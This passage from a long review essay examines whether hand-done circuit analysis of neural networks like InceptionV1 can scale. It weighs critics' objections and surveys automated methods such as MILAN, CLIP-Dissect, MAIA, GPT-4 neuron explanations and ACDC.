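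Very few people did this work. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits* by Cammarata and colleagues, Olah first worked out that the network builds curve detectors from lines and edges, and Cammarata investigated the details. Olah also made the hand-written copy, which Cammarata expanded for the article. By January 2021 the project's chat channel had more than 600 members, about twice Olah's 2020 count, but the article lists only six authors.

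A person-year here is 2,000 working hours. The times in the table are assumptions. An hour per neuron matches the rough estimate above. Fifty hours is what each of the ten curve detectors would have taken if one person had spent three months, or 500 hours, on all of them. The larger model is hypothetical, with 100 layers of 50,000 neurons each.

| Task | Time for each | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
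| InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons | 1 hour | 5 |
| InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons | 50 hours | 250 |
| 122,880 pairs of neurons between layers 3a and 3b | 1 minute | 1 |
| The larger model's 5 million neurons | 1 hour | 2,500 |
| 2.5 billion pairs between two of its layers | 1 minute | 21,000 |

Analyzing InceptionV1 by hand looks manageable for a well-funded institute, even at the slower rate, but the larger model does not, mainly because of the number of connections. Doubling the width of two layers doubles the number of neurons but quadruples the number of connections between the layers. Researchers can save time by skipping the weak connections, as they did for the curve detectors, but then their explanation leaves out whatever those connections do together.

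Olah acknowledged the problem in a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He called scaling "the main downside of circuits" and said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. That is about 0.7% of InceptionV1's 7 million. The largest language models already had hundreds of billions of parameters, and a model with 100 billion is two million times the size of that circuit.

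In 2023, researchers at DeepMind tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the team worked intensively for months and found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one task. These components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were probably involved too. The study suggests that people can find part of a circuit in a model of this size, but that each task takes a lot of work.

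### Who thinks of the explanation?

Casper's scaling argument concerns the difficulty of hand analysis as well as the hours it takes. Researchers can test an explanation of a circuit in many ways, but he considered thinking of one the hard part. He compared it to writing a program to match a given behaviour, or translating a program from one language to another. In the circuits work, people supplied the explanations, which he thought possible only because the tasks had solutions that were easy to guess. Since people use neural networks for problems whose solutions they can't write down, he expected dangerous failures in advanced systems to come from mechanisms that nobody would readily guess. Hiring more analysts would not help much in finding those mechanisms. He concluded that the only hope for scaling was to automate the search for explanations.

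High-low frequency detectors are a partial counterexample, because the researchers found them unexpectedly and only then examined the weights to see how the network produces them. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, they could imagine several circuits that would produce such detectors. The weights showed that each detector combines the same two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones, in a different spatial arrangement. The researchers only had to recognize this explanation, which is easier than guessing it in advance.

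A difficult task may consist of many easy steps. Nobody can write a program from scratch that recognizes a thousand kinds of object, but a rule that identifies cars by windows above wheels is easy to understand. Olah and colleagues suggested that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits. If so, people might understand the parts of a program even if, as Casper observed, they cannot write the whole program.

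The published circuits don't show that most of a network divides up this way. In retrospect, the group found even the high-low frequency detectors "simple and elegant". Casper's argument remains a serious problem for computations that are still complicated after someone has found them, and the best-documented circuits provide few examples of these.

A reader of Casper's post thought that full automation was too high a bar. The reader argued that people and software could generate explanations together, as long as the amount of human work grew more slowly than any power of the network's size, for example with its logarithm. The growth rate makes a large difference, as the next table shows by scaling up from five person-years for InceptionV1 to the hypothetical model with 5 million neurons.

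| Human labour grows with | Person-years for the larger model |
|---|---|
| The number of neurons | 2,500 |
| Its square root | 112 |
| Its logarithm | 8 |

Only the last row meets the reader's condition. The comment sets a target for future methods, but it is not evidence that any method reaches it. The hand analysis of InceptionV1 was much closer to the first row, because someone had to examine each additional neuron.

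### Molecules, cells and neurons

Hendrycks and Hiscott object that the circuits approach starts at the wrong level. They describe AI models as complex systems, in which countless weak, nonlinear connections between parts produce properties that a few parts alone would not have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors influenced the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott consider it a mere assumption that an AI model reasons in steps a person could grasp.

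The comparison with weather is limited because neurons in a trained network, unlike molecules of the same gas, are not interchangeable. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because averages such as temperature and pressure capture most of what a forecast needs. In the ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues, removing twenty particular units greatly affected the network's performance on one kind of scene but barely affected its performance overall. Networks may have useful large-scale properties, but a simple average over neurons would hide this kind of specialization.

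The comparison with biology could support either side, because it doesn't show whether a neuron is more like a cell or a subatomic particle. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that nobody could understand living things by starting from subatomic particles. But the circuits researchers chose the comparison with cells, from which biologists have learned a great deal.

Networks are also easier to study than brains or weather. A researcher can record every neuron, change one weight and run the same input again. Another advantage, Olah told 80,000 Hours, is that everyone can study exactly the same network. These advantages remove many measurement problems but don't reduce the number of parts in a network.

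Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and they take this to mean that individual components reveal little. Alternatively, the remaining parts may compensate, or the measure of overall behaviour may be too coarse, as overall accuracy was for AlexNet's bed unit.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could explain terabytes of weights, a much simpler model would probably have done the job. That is a good argument against short explanations, but the circuits researchers had not promised short ones. Evan Hubinger described their ambition in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), which he wrote after long exchanges with Olah. Olah imagined translating a network into code that people could understand, even if the code was as large as the Linux kernel.

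Olah called Hubinger's post "pretty accurate". In the comments, another reader asked how closely such code would have to match the network. Gabriel Goh answered that it should replace the network without changing its final accuracy. The researchers could round the weights and drop any that made no difference, but they did not want a mere approximation.

Programmers can study one part of the Linux kernel without understanding all of it, because its developers divided it into parts that people could work on. Ordinary training, by contrast, rewards a network for correct answers whether or not its parts make sense separately. A faithful translation of the network might therefore be very long and hard to divide up.

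Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about exceptions is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity deals with cases where no simple rule works, and risks often arise in these cases. A simplified explanation leaves out these cases. The hand-written curve detector is a small example, since it omits the original's handling of colour and texture. Olah told 80,000 Hours that people can replace the part of a network they have understood with hand-written weights. To meet Goh's standard, the network would also have to stay just as accurate.

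### Clearer concepts, more people and larger structures

Olah's most optimistic answer is that stronger networks may be easier to interpret. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, by Hubinger, describes Olah's theory that weaker networks lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. Olah found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until networks reached about human-level performance. Beyond that point, he expected their concepts to remain clear but become increasingly alien to people.

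Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, did not find the evidence strong. He argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network's parts, just as neuroscientists struggle to recover familiar human concepts from the brain's wiring. He also did not expect manual inspection of all the weights and neurons to scale.

Later evidence gives Olah's theory little support. The MIT group matched more concepts to units in InceptionV1 than in AlexNet, but in the 2023 comparison of nine networks, none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. In 2021 Olah cited Jacob Hilton's finding that features became more interpretable as the training data became more diverse. Olah thought this was perhaps the most rigorous result in favour of his view. However, a developer can increase the diversity of data without increasing size, and vice versa.

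Olah also told 80,000 Hours that, if the stakes were high enough, having 1,000 people systematically audit a network did not seem "entirely crazy". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked why society should stop at 1,000 if these systems came to make up a large part of the economy. 1,000 auditors would need two and a half years to do the 2,500 person-years of work for the hypothetical model. But that estimate allows only an hour per neuron and no time for the connections, and the developer might replace the model before the auditors finished.

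Analysts could also save labour by deciding which parts of a model deserve attention. In his 2020 slides, Olah proposed looking for a hierarchy among circuits, so that people could understand groups of them together. He also proposed studying the differences between two networks, so that analysts would not have to start again with each new model. In the interview, he compared larger structures to tissues in the body. Just as a doctor treating a heart problem does not need to analyse the foot, an auditor worried about manipulation might look closely only at the part of a model that handles social reasoning.

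This brings Olah closer to Hendrycks and Hiscott, who also want researchers to start from higher-level properties. They still disagree about whether researchers need circuits at all. Olah sees circuits as a foundation for checking claims about larger structures, much as axioms are in mathematics. But the approach is safe only if the map is accurate, because auditors will not look for important computations in parts they have labelled harmless.

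He was less enthusiastic about using other AI systems to do the analysis. He called automation "a good fallback" but preferred that people understand networks themselves, and he worried about combining two sets of immature ideas.

### Understanding many copies at once

The researchers also hoped to save work by finding motifs, recurring patterns that allow someone to understand many circuits at once. They borrowed the term from systems biology. The most useful motif was symmetry. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe how InceptionV1 contains many transformed copies of the same feature. Some are rotated, and others differ in scale or colour or are mirror images. The technical name for this symmetry is equivariance:

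f(g · x) = g · f(x)

For the curve detectors, x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations at one position, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a turn. Rotating the image and then reading the activations gives roughly the same result as reading the activations first and then shifting each one to the next detector in the family.

The weights have a matching symmetry. If T replaces each neuron with its rotated counterpart, then

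W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where W is the connection between two neurons, and its grid of weights rotates as well. Suppose ten early curve detectors each connect to ten later ones. That makes 100 grids, but if each grid depends only on the angle between the two orientations, an analyst needs to study ten of them and can obtain the other 90 by rotation. Olah told 80,000 Hours that symmetry simplified the analysis of the curve circuits by a factor of 50.

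This is a large reduction in work, but it closes only a small part of the gap. A model with 100 billion parameters is two million times the size of the curve circuit, and dividing that by 50 still leaves a factor of 40,000. The reduction also applies only where the symmetry exists. If half of a network's circuits become 50 times easier to analyze and the other half become no easier, the total work falls by only 49%.

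Olah and colleagues also found that rotated copies are common in early layers but less prominent in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs are more common. A mirrored pair can at most halve the work of analysis, and some families lack one of the expected copies. The researchers' diagram of how curve detectors connect uses four detectors 90 degrees apart, which they said they chose for their clean weights and even spacing. A typical set would probably take more work to explain.

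Other motifs help less. Olah said that unions, in which a neuron combines two cases such as left-facing and right-facing dog heads, don't make analysis much easier. The group also counted superposition as a motif, but superposition makes analysis harder.

A mathematical result gives one reason to expect symmetry in other networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) proves that if a network as a whole respects a symmetry, some choice of weights computes the same function and makes every layer respect the symmetry too. The proof assumes the weights are identifiable, which roughly means that a network's function determines its weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the neurons.

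Suppose, for example, that a network gives the same output for every photograph and its mirror image. Mirroring the weight grids in every layer would produce a second network that computes the same function. If the function determines the weights up to the order of neurons within each layer, the second network must be the original with its neurons reordered. In that case, every neuron either has a mirrored partner in its layer or is its own mirror image.

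The theorem does not depend on a particular network design, but researchers have established its identifiability assumption only for some classes of network. The theorem also requires a symmetry of the whole network, which is a strict condition. There is good reason for an image classifier to treat a photograph and its mirror image alike, but less reason for it to treat an upside-down photograph the same way. The theorem therefore fits the mirrored pairs in InceptionV1's middle layers better than it fits the ten rotated curve detectors.

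### Do the same features form in other networks?

If universality holds, researchers who have understood a feature in one network can recognize it in the next. According to Olah and colleagues, good evidence for universality would show that the same features form in many networks and that the same pattern of weights connects them. Showing that features respond to the same photographs would not be enough, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies could both do that.

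The table lists examples from networks other than InceptionV1 that appear in *Zoom In* or *High-Low Frequency Detectors*. A dash means neither article shows an example.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Same two components in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| VGG19 | Yes | Yes | – |
| ResNetV2-50 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| InceptionV3 | – | Yes | Yes |
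| InceptionV4 | – | Yes | – |

The high-low frequency detectors also appear at similar depths in different networks. They are about 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 and 33% of the way through InceptionV4, the same as in InceptionV1. In a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places, the researchers found candidate detectors for three orientations.

The last column is the best evidence because it concerns circuits. The researchers approximated the weights leading into the detectors as a combination of two patterns. In all three networks, one pattern corresponded to fine detail and the other to smooth texture, as in InceptionV1. The researchers chose the number of patterns, but nothing forced the patterns to have the same meaning in each network.

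Olah and colleagues also trained a new network, loosely based on InceptionV1, to test whether building in symmetry would lead to the same features. They forced half its neurons to have 16 rotated copies and the other half to respond the same way to rotated images. The network classified images very badly, which they attributed to a lack of tuning. But its layer 3b had families similar to InceptionV1's detectors for curves, boundaries, sharp curves that stick out and fur direction. They considered this a successful prediction. The result is better evidence than another example from an existing network, although the new network's design resembled the one that had suggested the prediction.

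In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Olah said that curve detectors exist in every vision model his team had looked at. He told 80,000 Hours that the early layers of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also contained many familiar features, but that the neurons in its last layers were very different from any his team had seen. This limits how much work universality can save, because the features that reappear most reliably are in early vision, where hand analysis was already easiest.

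The networks in the table are also all convolutional, so they cannot show whether the same circuits form in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between any of them. The shared design of convolutional networks may itself encourage similar early features. In the 2023 comparison, people found it harder to predict the neurons of the vision transformer ViT than those of InceptionV1.

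Even if universality held completely, a full catalogue of InceptionV1 would help more with another network of its size than with a much larger one. The catalogue would describe about 10,000 neurons. The hypothetical larger model has 500 times as many, and unless most of them were variants of catalogued features, researchers would have to analyze the rest from scratch.

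## How much of the hand work has been automated?

Analyzing a circuit by hand involves describing what each neuron responds to, checking the descriptions, and working out which connections produce the responses. Software can now describe a neuron in a fraction of a second and do part of the checking, though many of its descriptions are vague or wrong. It can also find the connections that matter for a given task, but people still have to explain what those connections compute.

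### Choosing from a list of concepts

Network Dissection, which MIT researchers used to count interpretable units, also automatically names each unit after the concept whose labels best overlap with its strongest activations. People have to label the images first, but they don't have to look at the units.

Zhou and colleagues compared these names with descriptions people wrote for units in AlexNet. Raters saw 15 images with the unit's active patches highlighted and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. They did not know whether a person or the software had chosen the phrase. The table shows the average share of votes in favour.

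| AlexNet layer | Human description | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

The comparison favours people somewhat, because it covers only units whose human description had already passed a separate check. Some of the disagreements were also not clear errors. For one unit, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the software chose "crosswalk", which raises the old question of whether a unit detects an object or a pattern that accompanies it. The software did badly on textures in the first layer, where its names got 26% of the votes and the human descriptions got 68%.

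A fixed list also prevents the software from finding anything its designers did not expect, and adding a concept means marking it pixel by pixel in many images. Bau and colleagues later replaced the human labels with a segmentation model, which outlines objects automatically. But Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that training that model still takes densely labelled images, and that its concepts are limited to those in the labels.

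### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each neuron instead of choosing a name from a list. The researchers took about 20,000 units from seven networks and had three people describe the image regions that activated each one. They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train a model that captions sets of image regions.

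To describe a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most and generates candidate phrases. It then scores each phrase d by

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of active image regions, p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe those regions as d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all. The second term penalizes phrases that fit almost everything.

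Suppose people would call a set of regions "objects" with probability 0.1 and "splashes of water" with probability 0.04. Suppose also that they use "objects" for 5% of all neurons and "splashes of water" for only 0.01%. On the first term alone, "objects" would score higher. With λ at 0.2, the value the researchers chose, "objects" scores −1.70 and "splashes of water" −1.38, so MILAN picks the more specific phrase.

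The researchers tested MILAN on networks left out of its training. They compared its phrases with human ones using BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning and gives identical texts a score of 1. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, while Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN did better, but the scores don't measure how often it was right, because two people may also describe the same neuron in different words.

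MILAN described a neuron for brass instruments as detecting noodle dishes, and it left out cupcakes when describing a neuron that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. The second mistake is worrying for circuit analysis because it makes a polysemantic neuron look as if it responds to only one thing. The researchers called the comparison a "sanity check" and said it was not direct evidence that MILAN was useful or reliable. According to *CoSy* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate such descriptions, MILAN's dependence on its collection of human descriptions also limits its use on other tasks.

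CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP instead of such a collection. CLIP converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when an image and a text match. The software uses CLIP to score how well each candidate word matches each test image, and it records the neuron's average activation on each image. It then names the neuron after the word whose match scores best fit the neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng usually used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates.

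CLIP-Dissect tested its method on the last layer of a ResNet-50, where the right answers are known because each neuron stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. When the candidate names were the class names and the test images came from ImageNet, the method named 95% of the neurons correctly. Accuracy fell to 46% with images from CIFAR-100, a different collection of photographs, and to 16% with the ImageNet images but a simpler measure of how well a name fits a neuron. The simpler measure probably gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron, so the better one uses only the 100 images that activate it most.

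Last-layer neurons are also the easiest to name, because whoever trains the network has already chosen what each one should detect. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, Oikarinen and Weng found that the description was a good match for 65.5% on average. That figure is probably a better guide than last-layer results to how well the method would work on the middle of an unfamiliar network.

Its speed is more impressive. The table shows how long each method took to describe the neurons in five layers of the ResNet-50 on the same hardware. Compositional Explanations, Mu and Andreas's method, searches for logical combinations of concepts.

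| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| MILAN | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
| Network Dissection | More than 4 hours |
| Compositional Explanations | Well over 14 hours |

The five layers have 3,904 neurons, so CLIP-Dissect described about 17 a second. The rough estimate for InceptionV1 is that the circuits researchers spent an hour on each neuron they understood, but they learned much more about it than a single word can express. A word such as "arch" would not distinguish ten curve detectors that differ only in orientation. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a neuron fires, which Oikarinen and Weng say makes simple visual features harder to identify. They add that current methods mostly fail to capture neurons that do different things at different levels of activation.

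### Grading an explanation by its predictions

In May 2023, researchers at OpenAI applied the same idea to language models, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much older GPT-2. GPT-4 receives pieces of text with the neuron's activation on each word or part of a word (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). It writes an explanation of the neuron and simulates the neuron's activations from that explanation, and then software calculates a score (InfoQ, 2023).

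In the simulation, GPT-4 has to rely on the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. If the explanation is "words for food", GPT-4 should predict a high activation on "bread" and a low one on "Tuesday". The explanation scores high if these predictions resemble the real activations. This is a better test than comparing the explanation with a human-written one, because how natural an explanation sounds is not a reliable guide to how well it predicts activations.

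In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, only about one in 300 of GPT-2's neurons (just over 1,000 of 307,200) had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Most of these neurons were "not very interesting". GPT-4 also explained neurons less well than people did. The technique worked poorly on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanation, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

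A low score could mean that the explanation is wrong, that GPT-4 simulated it badly, or that no short explanation exists. A high score mainly reflects how a neuron behaves on the texts that activate it most. OpenAI acknowledged that a high-scoring explanation may describe only a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar text, as the interpretations of BERT's neurons did. The explanations also leave out how the network produces a neuron's response and what effect that response has later. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences.

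### Agents that run experiments

MILAN and CLIP-Dissect label a neuron after a single pass over its responses. The circuits researchers instead formed a hypothesis, drew new curves to test it, and revised it. In 2024, *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* introduced MAIA, an attempt to automate this cycle.

MAIA is an agent, meaning a language model that decides which software tools to use and acts on the results. It uses a version of GPT-4 that can process images. To describe a neuron, it often starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most. It then tests possible explanations by writing short programs, which can generate new pictures from a written prompt, edit existing pictures and measure the neuron's response to each. In one experiment, MAIA added antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

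Editing pictures can separate what causes a detector to respond from what merely correlates with its response. Defenders of feature visualization considered this the method's main advantage over photographs. An agent that suspects a dog-head detector of responding only to snouts can request a picture of a snout without a dog. But the image generator may add the rest of the dog, and then the test can't isolate the snout's effect.

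The designers tested MAIA on 100 randomly chosen neurons from each of three vision networks. For a quarter of the neurons, human experts also ran experiments with the same tools and wrote descriptions. To compare the descriptions, GPT-4 turned each one into prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven that should have little effect. The team then measured how the neuron responded. MAIA's descriptions predicted the responses better than MILAN's in all three networks, and often did about as well as the experts'. MAIA also did better than MILAN on artificial neurons built so that the correct description was known.

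This comparison shows that MAIA improved on MILAN, but it is an easy test of accuracy. One example of a neutral picture was a red bus. If a neuron detects snouts, the description "dogs" would pass such a test, because pictures of dogs contain snouts and pictures of buses do not. People in the two-photograph experiments could succeed with vague ideas for the same reason.

MAIA was not fully automatic either, because people had to steer it away from confirmation bias and from drawing conclusions from a few examples. To reduce the bias, its designers let it have a new instance of GPT-4, without access to the earlier experiments, describe a set of pictures. Cammarata took a similar precaution when he labelled curves without seeing the activations.

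Later systems build on MAIA. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, an agent that looks for visual attributes a model relies on. SAIA can use several blocks of code in one experiment, reuse results from earlier ones, and run on newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *AnyBottle* (2026), MAIA is the component of a larger system that labels features found by sparse autoencoders. It is instructed to try only one to three prompts or edits at a time, and the system prompts it to conclude after 25 rounds. At that limit, labelling 10,000 neurons would take 250,000 rounds of experiments, so MAIA needs far more computing than CLIP-Dissect but hardly any more human labour.

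### Replacing the participants

Testing every neuron with human participants would be expensive, so Zimmermann and colleagues released their 2023 data partly to help others automate the test. They first tried to predict the results from simple properties of a neuron's activations, but failed. For example, neurons that fired rarely were no easier to understand than others, although they might be expected to detect something more specific.

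Software can also take the test, by choosing the photograph that looks more like the neuron's strongest reference images and less like its weakest ones. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced a machine interpretability score that estimates how understandable a neuron is without human judgements. The paper reported that the score correlates well with the earlier human results, and it also checked the score's predictions in a new experiment with people. Charts published with an earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, show that the score reproduces the 2023 study's ranking of networks.

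Reproducing the ranking is weaker evidence than agreement on single neurons, because the ranking covers only nine networks and errors on thousands of neurons can cancel out in an average. The score also has the same weaknesses as the human test, in which a polysemantic neuron can still get a high score.

The score estimates whether someone could recognize what activates a neuron, without producing or checking a description. OpenAI's score measures whether a particular explanation predicts the neuron's activations. A researcher could use the first score to decide which neurons are worth studying and the second to grade the resulting explanations.

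Zimmermann and colleagues also hope that developers will train networks to be more interpretable, on the principle that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". Training would be a much harder test of the score, because a network might learn to score well without becoming any clearer to people. Developers would therefore have to keep checking the score with human participants.

Human judgment is still the standard for evaluating features in current research. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features automatically but relied on people to judge them. It analyzed 13,400 responses from 377 participants. Some had to predict where a feature would be active in a new image, and others had to describe the feature.

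### Finding the connections

The circuits researchers also sorted neurons into families and traced the connections between them. *NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) automated part of this work for InceptionV1 itself. It lists the images that most activate each neuron and groups neurons that share many of these images. It then splits the groups by whether the neurons fire at the same places in those images. One of the groups contains two neurons in layer 4c that both respond to dog faces.

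The software also learns which neurons tend to fire together, such as those for dog faces and dog tails, and displays how groups in one layer influence groups in the next. It avoids comparing every pair of neurons, which would take about 50 million comparisons in a network of 10,000 neurons. Doubling the number of neurons therefore doubles the work instead of quadrupling it. In a large experiment, people generally found the groups coherent. But people chose the names in the published examples, and neurons that respond to the same things may compute their responses in different ways.

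Most later work on circuits starts with a task instead of a neuron. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into stages. Researchers choose a task and a set of inputs, then treat the network as a graph of parts and connections. They identify the parts that matter for the task and try to explain what each one does. Finally, they check whether the circuit behaves like the full network, whether it contains anything unnecessary and whether it leaves out anything important.

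Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm from 2023, automates the middle stage of circuit analysis, which is identifying the parts that matter. It replaces the signal along a connection with the signal from a different input and measures how much the network's output changes. If the change is small, it removes the connection. The connections that remain after many such tests form the candidate circuit.

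Automated testing saves a great deal of human time. If one test takes a hundredth of a second, software could test the 122,880 connections between InceptionV1's layers 3a and 3b on one image in about 20 minutes. A person who spent a minute on each would need a year of full-time work. But for the hypothetical larger model, with 2.5 billion connections between two layers, the software would take more than nine months to test a single image.

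A faster method, attribution patching, estimates the effect of many replacements at once:

estimated effect = (altered activation − normal activation) × slope

The slope describes how quickly the network's output changes when that activation changes slightly. The estimate can be badly wrong when a small change has no effect but a large one does. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −1, so its output is 0, and replacing one of its inputs would raise both the sum and the output to 3. A slight change in the sum would leave the output at 0, so the slope is 0 and the method predicts no effect. Researchers therefore use these estimates to choose which connections to test properly.

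Finding the right connections is still difficult. Sharkey and colleagues report that simple early circuits did not reproduce the network's behaviour closely, and that measures of this match depend on how the researcher makes the replacements. A circuit can also match the network's average performance on a task but match it badly on individual inputs. Some parts are easy to miss because they become active only when another part fails, or because they work against the right answer.

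Casper's warning that a search for circuits may only compress the network applies here too. ACDC reduces this risk by testing connections inside the intact network, but it does not explain the connections it keeps. According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers still guess by intuition what each part does, then design experiments to test their guesses.

Automatic descriptions of two neurons are little help in predicting the strength of the connection between them. Oikarinen and Weng used CLIP-Dissect to examine the connections into the last layer of ResNet-50 and found that stronger weights tended to connect neurons with more similar meanings. But the correlation across all two million weights was only 0.12, so similarity of meaning accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in the weights. Among the 50,000 largest weights, the correlation was 0.258, and similarity accounted for about 7%.

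Some researchers have combined several automated steps, using sparse autoencoder features as the parts of the circuit. But Sharkey and colleagues conclude that fully automating the current process would not produce satisfactory explanations. They think the methods for dividing networks into parts and describing those parts need to improve first.

### Did the critics cause the turn to automation?

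Casper and Räuker et al. called for automation, and much more of it exists now than when they wrote. But researchers had begun automating the work earlier, and they did not mention these critics when explaining why. The table shows the reasons they gave.

| Method | Year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 2017 | Zhou and colleagues: human evaluation "is not scalable" to larger networks |
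| NeuroCartography | 2021 | Park and colleagues: inspecting individual neurons "can be time-consuming" |
| MILAN | 2022 | *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*: visualizations leave "much of the work of interpretation up to human users" |
| CLIP-Dissect | 2022 | Oikarinen and Weng: manual inspection takes "large amounts of manual effort" |
| GPT-4 explanations | 2023 | OpenAI: manual inspection "doesn't scale well" |
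| MAIA | 2024 | *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*: earlier automatic labels are "often low precision" |
| Machine interpretability score | 2024 | Zimmermann and colleagues: human evaluation "is not scalable" |

The first four methods predate Casper's posts, and Network Dissection also predates the Circuits thread. All seven predate Hendrycks and Hiscott's article. The MIT methods come from overlapping groups of researchers. David Bau and Antonio Torralba helped develop both Network Dissection and MILAN, and MAIA's designers, who describe MILAN as their own earlier work, built MAIA because they were dissatisfied with their previous methods.

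The stated reasons for automation resemble the critics' objection about scale, but several refer to the circuits work itself. Oikarinen and Weng cite *Zoom In* as an example of high-quality explanations that take a lot of labour. Park and colleagues note that Olah's group "manually curated" its examples of similar neurons. Anyone who wanted such explanations for a larger network could see the problem of scale without reading a critique.

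The circuits researchers also turned to automation. In their technical paper on the GPT-4 explanations, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Nick Cammarata, who had labelled curves by hand, with the initial idea and with showing that a simple version worked. Gabriel Goh was another author, and the team thanked Olah for discussions. OpenAI's own aim was "to automate the alignment research work itself", so that research on making AI safe could keep up with AI development.

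Better models made much of this automation possible. CLIP-Dissect depends on CLIP, and MAIA needed a language model that could interpret pictures and write programs. OpenAI found that more capable models wrote better explanations. MILAN is a partial exception, because it used an image-captioning design from 2015 and an even older kind of language model. Its main new component was a set of 60,000 human descriptions, which researchers could have gathered years earlier.

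Some evidence suggests that the critics had an influence, mostly on how researchers describe the remaining problems. In their 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues, including Casper, warn of "streetlight interpretability", the habit of studying tasks chosen for their simplicity. Casper had made the same complaint in 2023. MAIA's designers cite a diagnostic method he worked on among the procedures behind their tools. Papers do not record every influence, so the critics may have encouraged more people to work on automation than citations show.

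Casper wrote in 2023 that people in AI safety had discussed automated interpretability for years but had made little progress. He wanted software that could propose how a network computes something, which he considered the hardest part. MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA propose what a neuron responds to, and ACDC finds connections without explaining them, so that part still depends largely on people.

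## Did the work produce anything engineers could use?

A description of a neuron is of little use to an engineer, however quickly software can produce it, unless it helps to find a fault, repair a model or design a better one. Casper looked for practical results that mechanistic work had produced by 2023, such as techniques for diagnosing, debugging and editing models, better training penalties, and new architectures, and found few. He wanted exploratory research to continue, but thought it took up too much of the field's effort and that researchers should be able to explain how it could plausibly lead to something practical.

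He asked for competitive tools, meaning ones that compare well with other ways of doing the same job. Tracing a circuit adds little if it reveals a fault that an engineer could have found in an afternoon by trying unusual inputs.

Casper also objected that researchers worked on toy tasks, simple problems with little practical importance, and did not explain why they had picked them. Someone who tries several tasks and reports only the one that worked makes a method look better than it is. The objection is only partly fair to the vision work, because InceptionV1 was a real network that had won a competition, and the circuits researchers did explain why they studied curve detectors. But their reasons show that curves make a good test case, not that an engineer needs to know how a network detects them.

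Segerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, had listed 20 ways it might help with AI safety, and the post began as a reply. Segerie argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, "it is probably better to do it without it". He wrote that researchers mostly notice a phenomenon in a model's behaviour and only then look inside the model to explain it. He thought researchers had already tested, in vision, the idea of making models safer by labelling all their neurons. Methods such as MILAN and CLIP-Dissect had produced the labels, but people still made vision systems robust in the same way as before. He also doubted that anyone could judge a model's danger from a list of its features, since a neuron that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognize guns.

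A rule this broad is hard to test, but for a particular finding one can ask whether researchers needed to trace a circuit or could have used a simpler method.

### Mistakes predicted from a map

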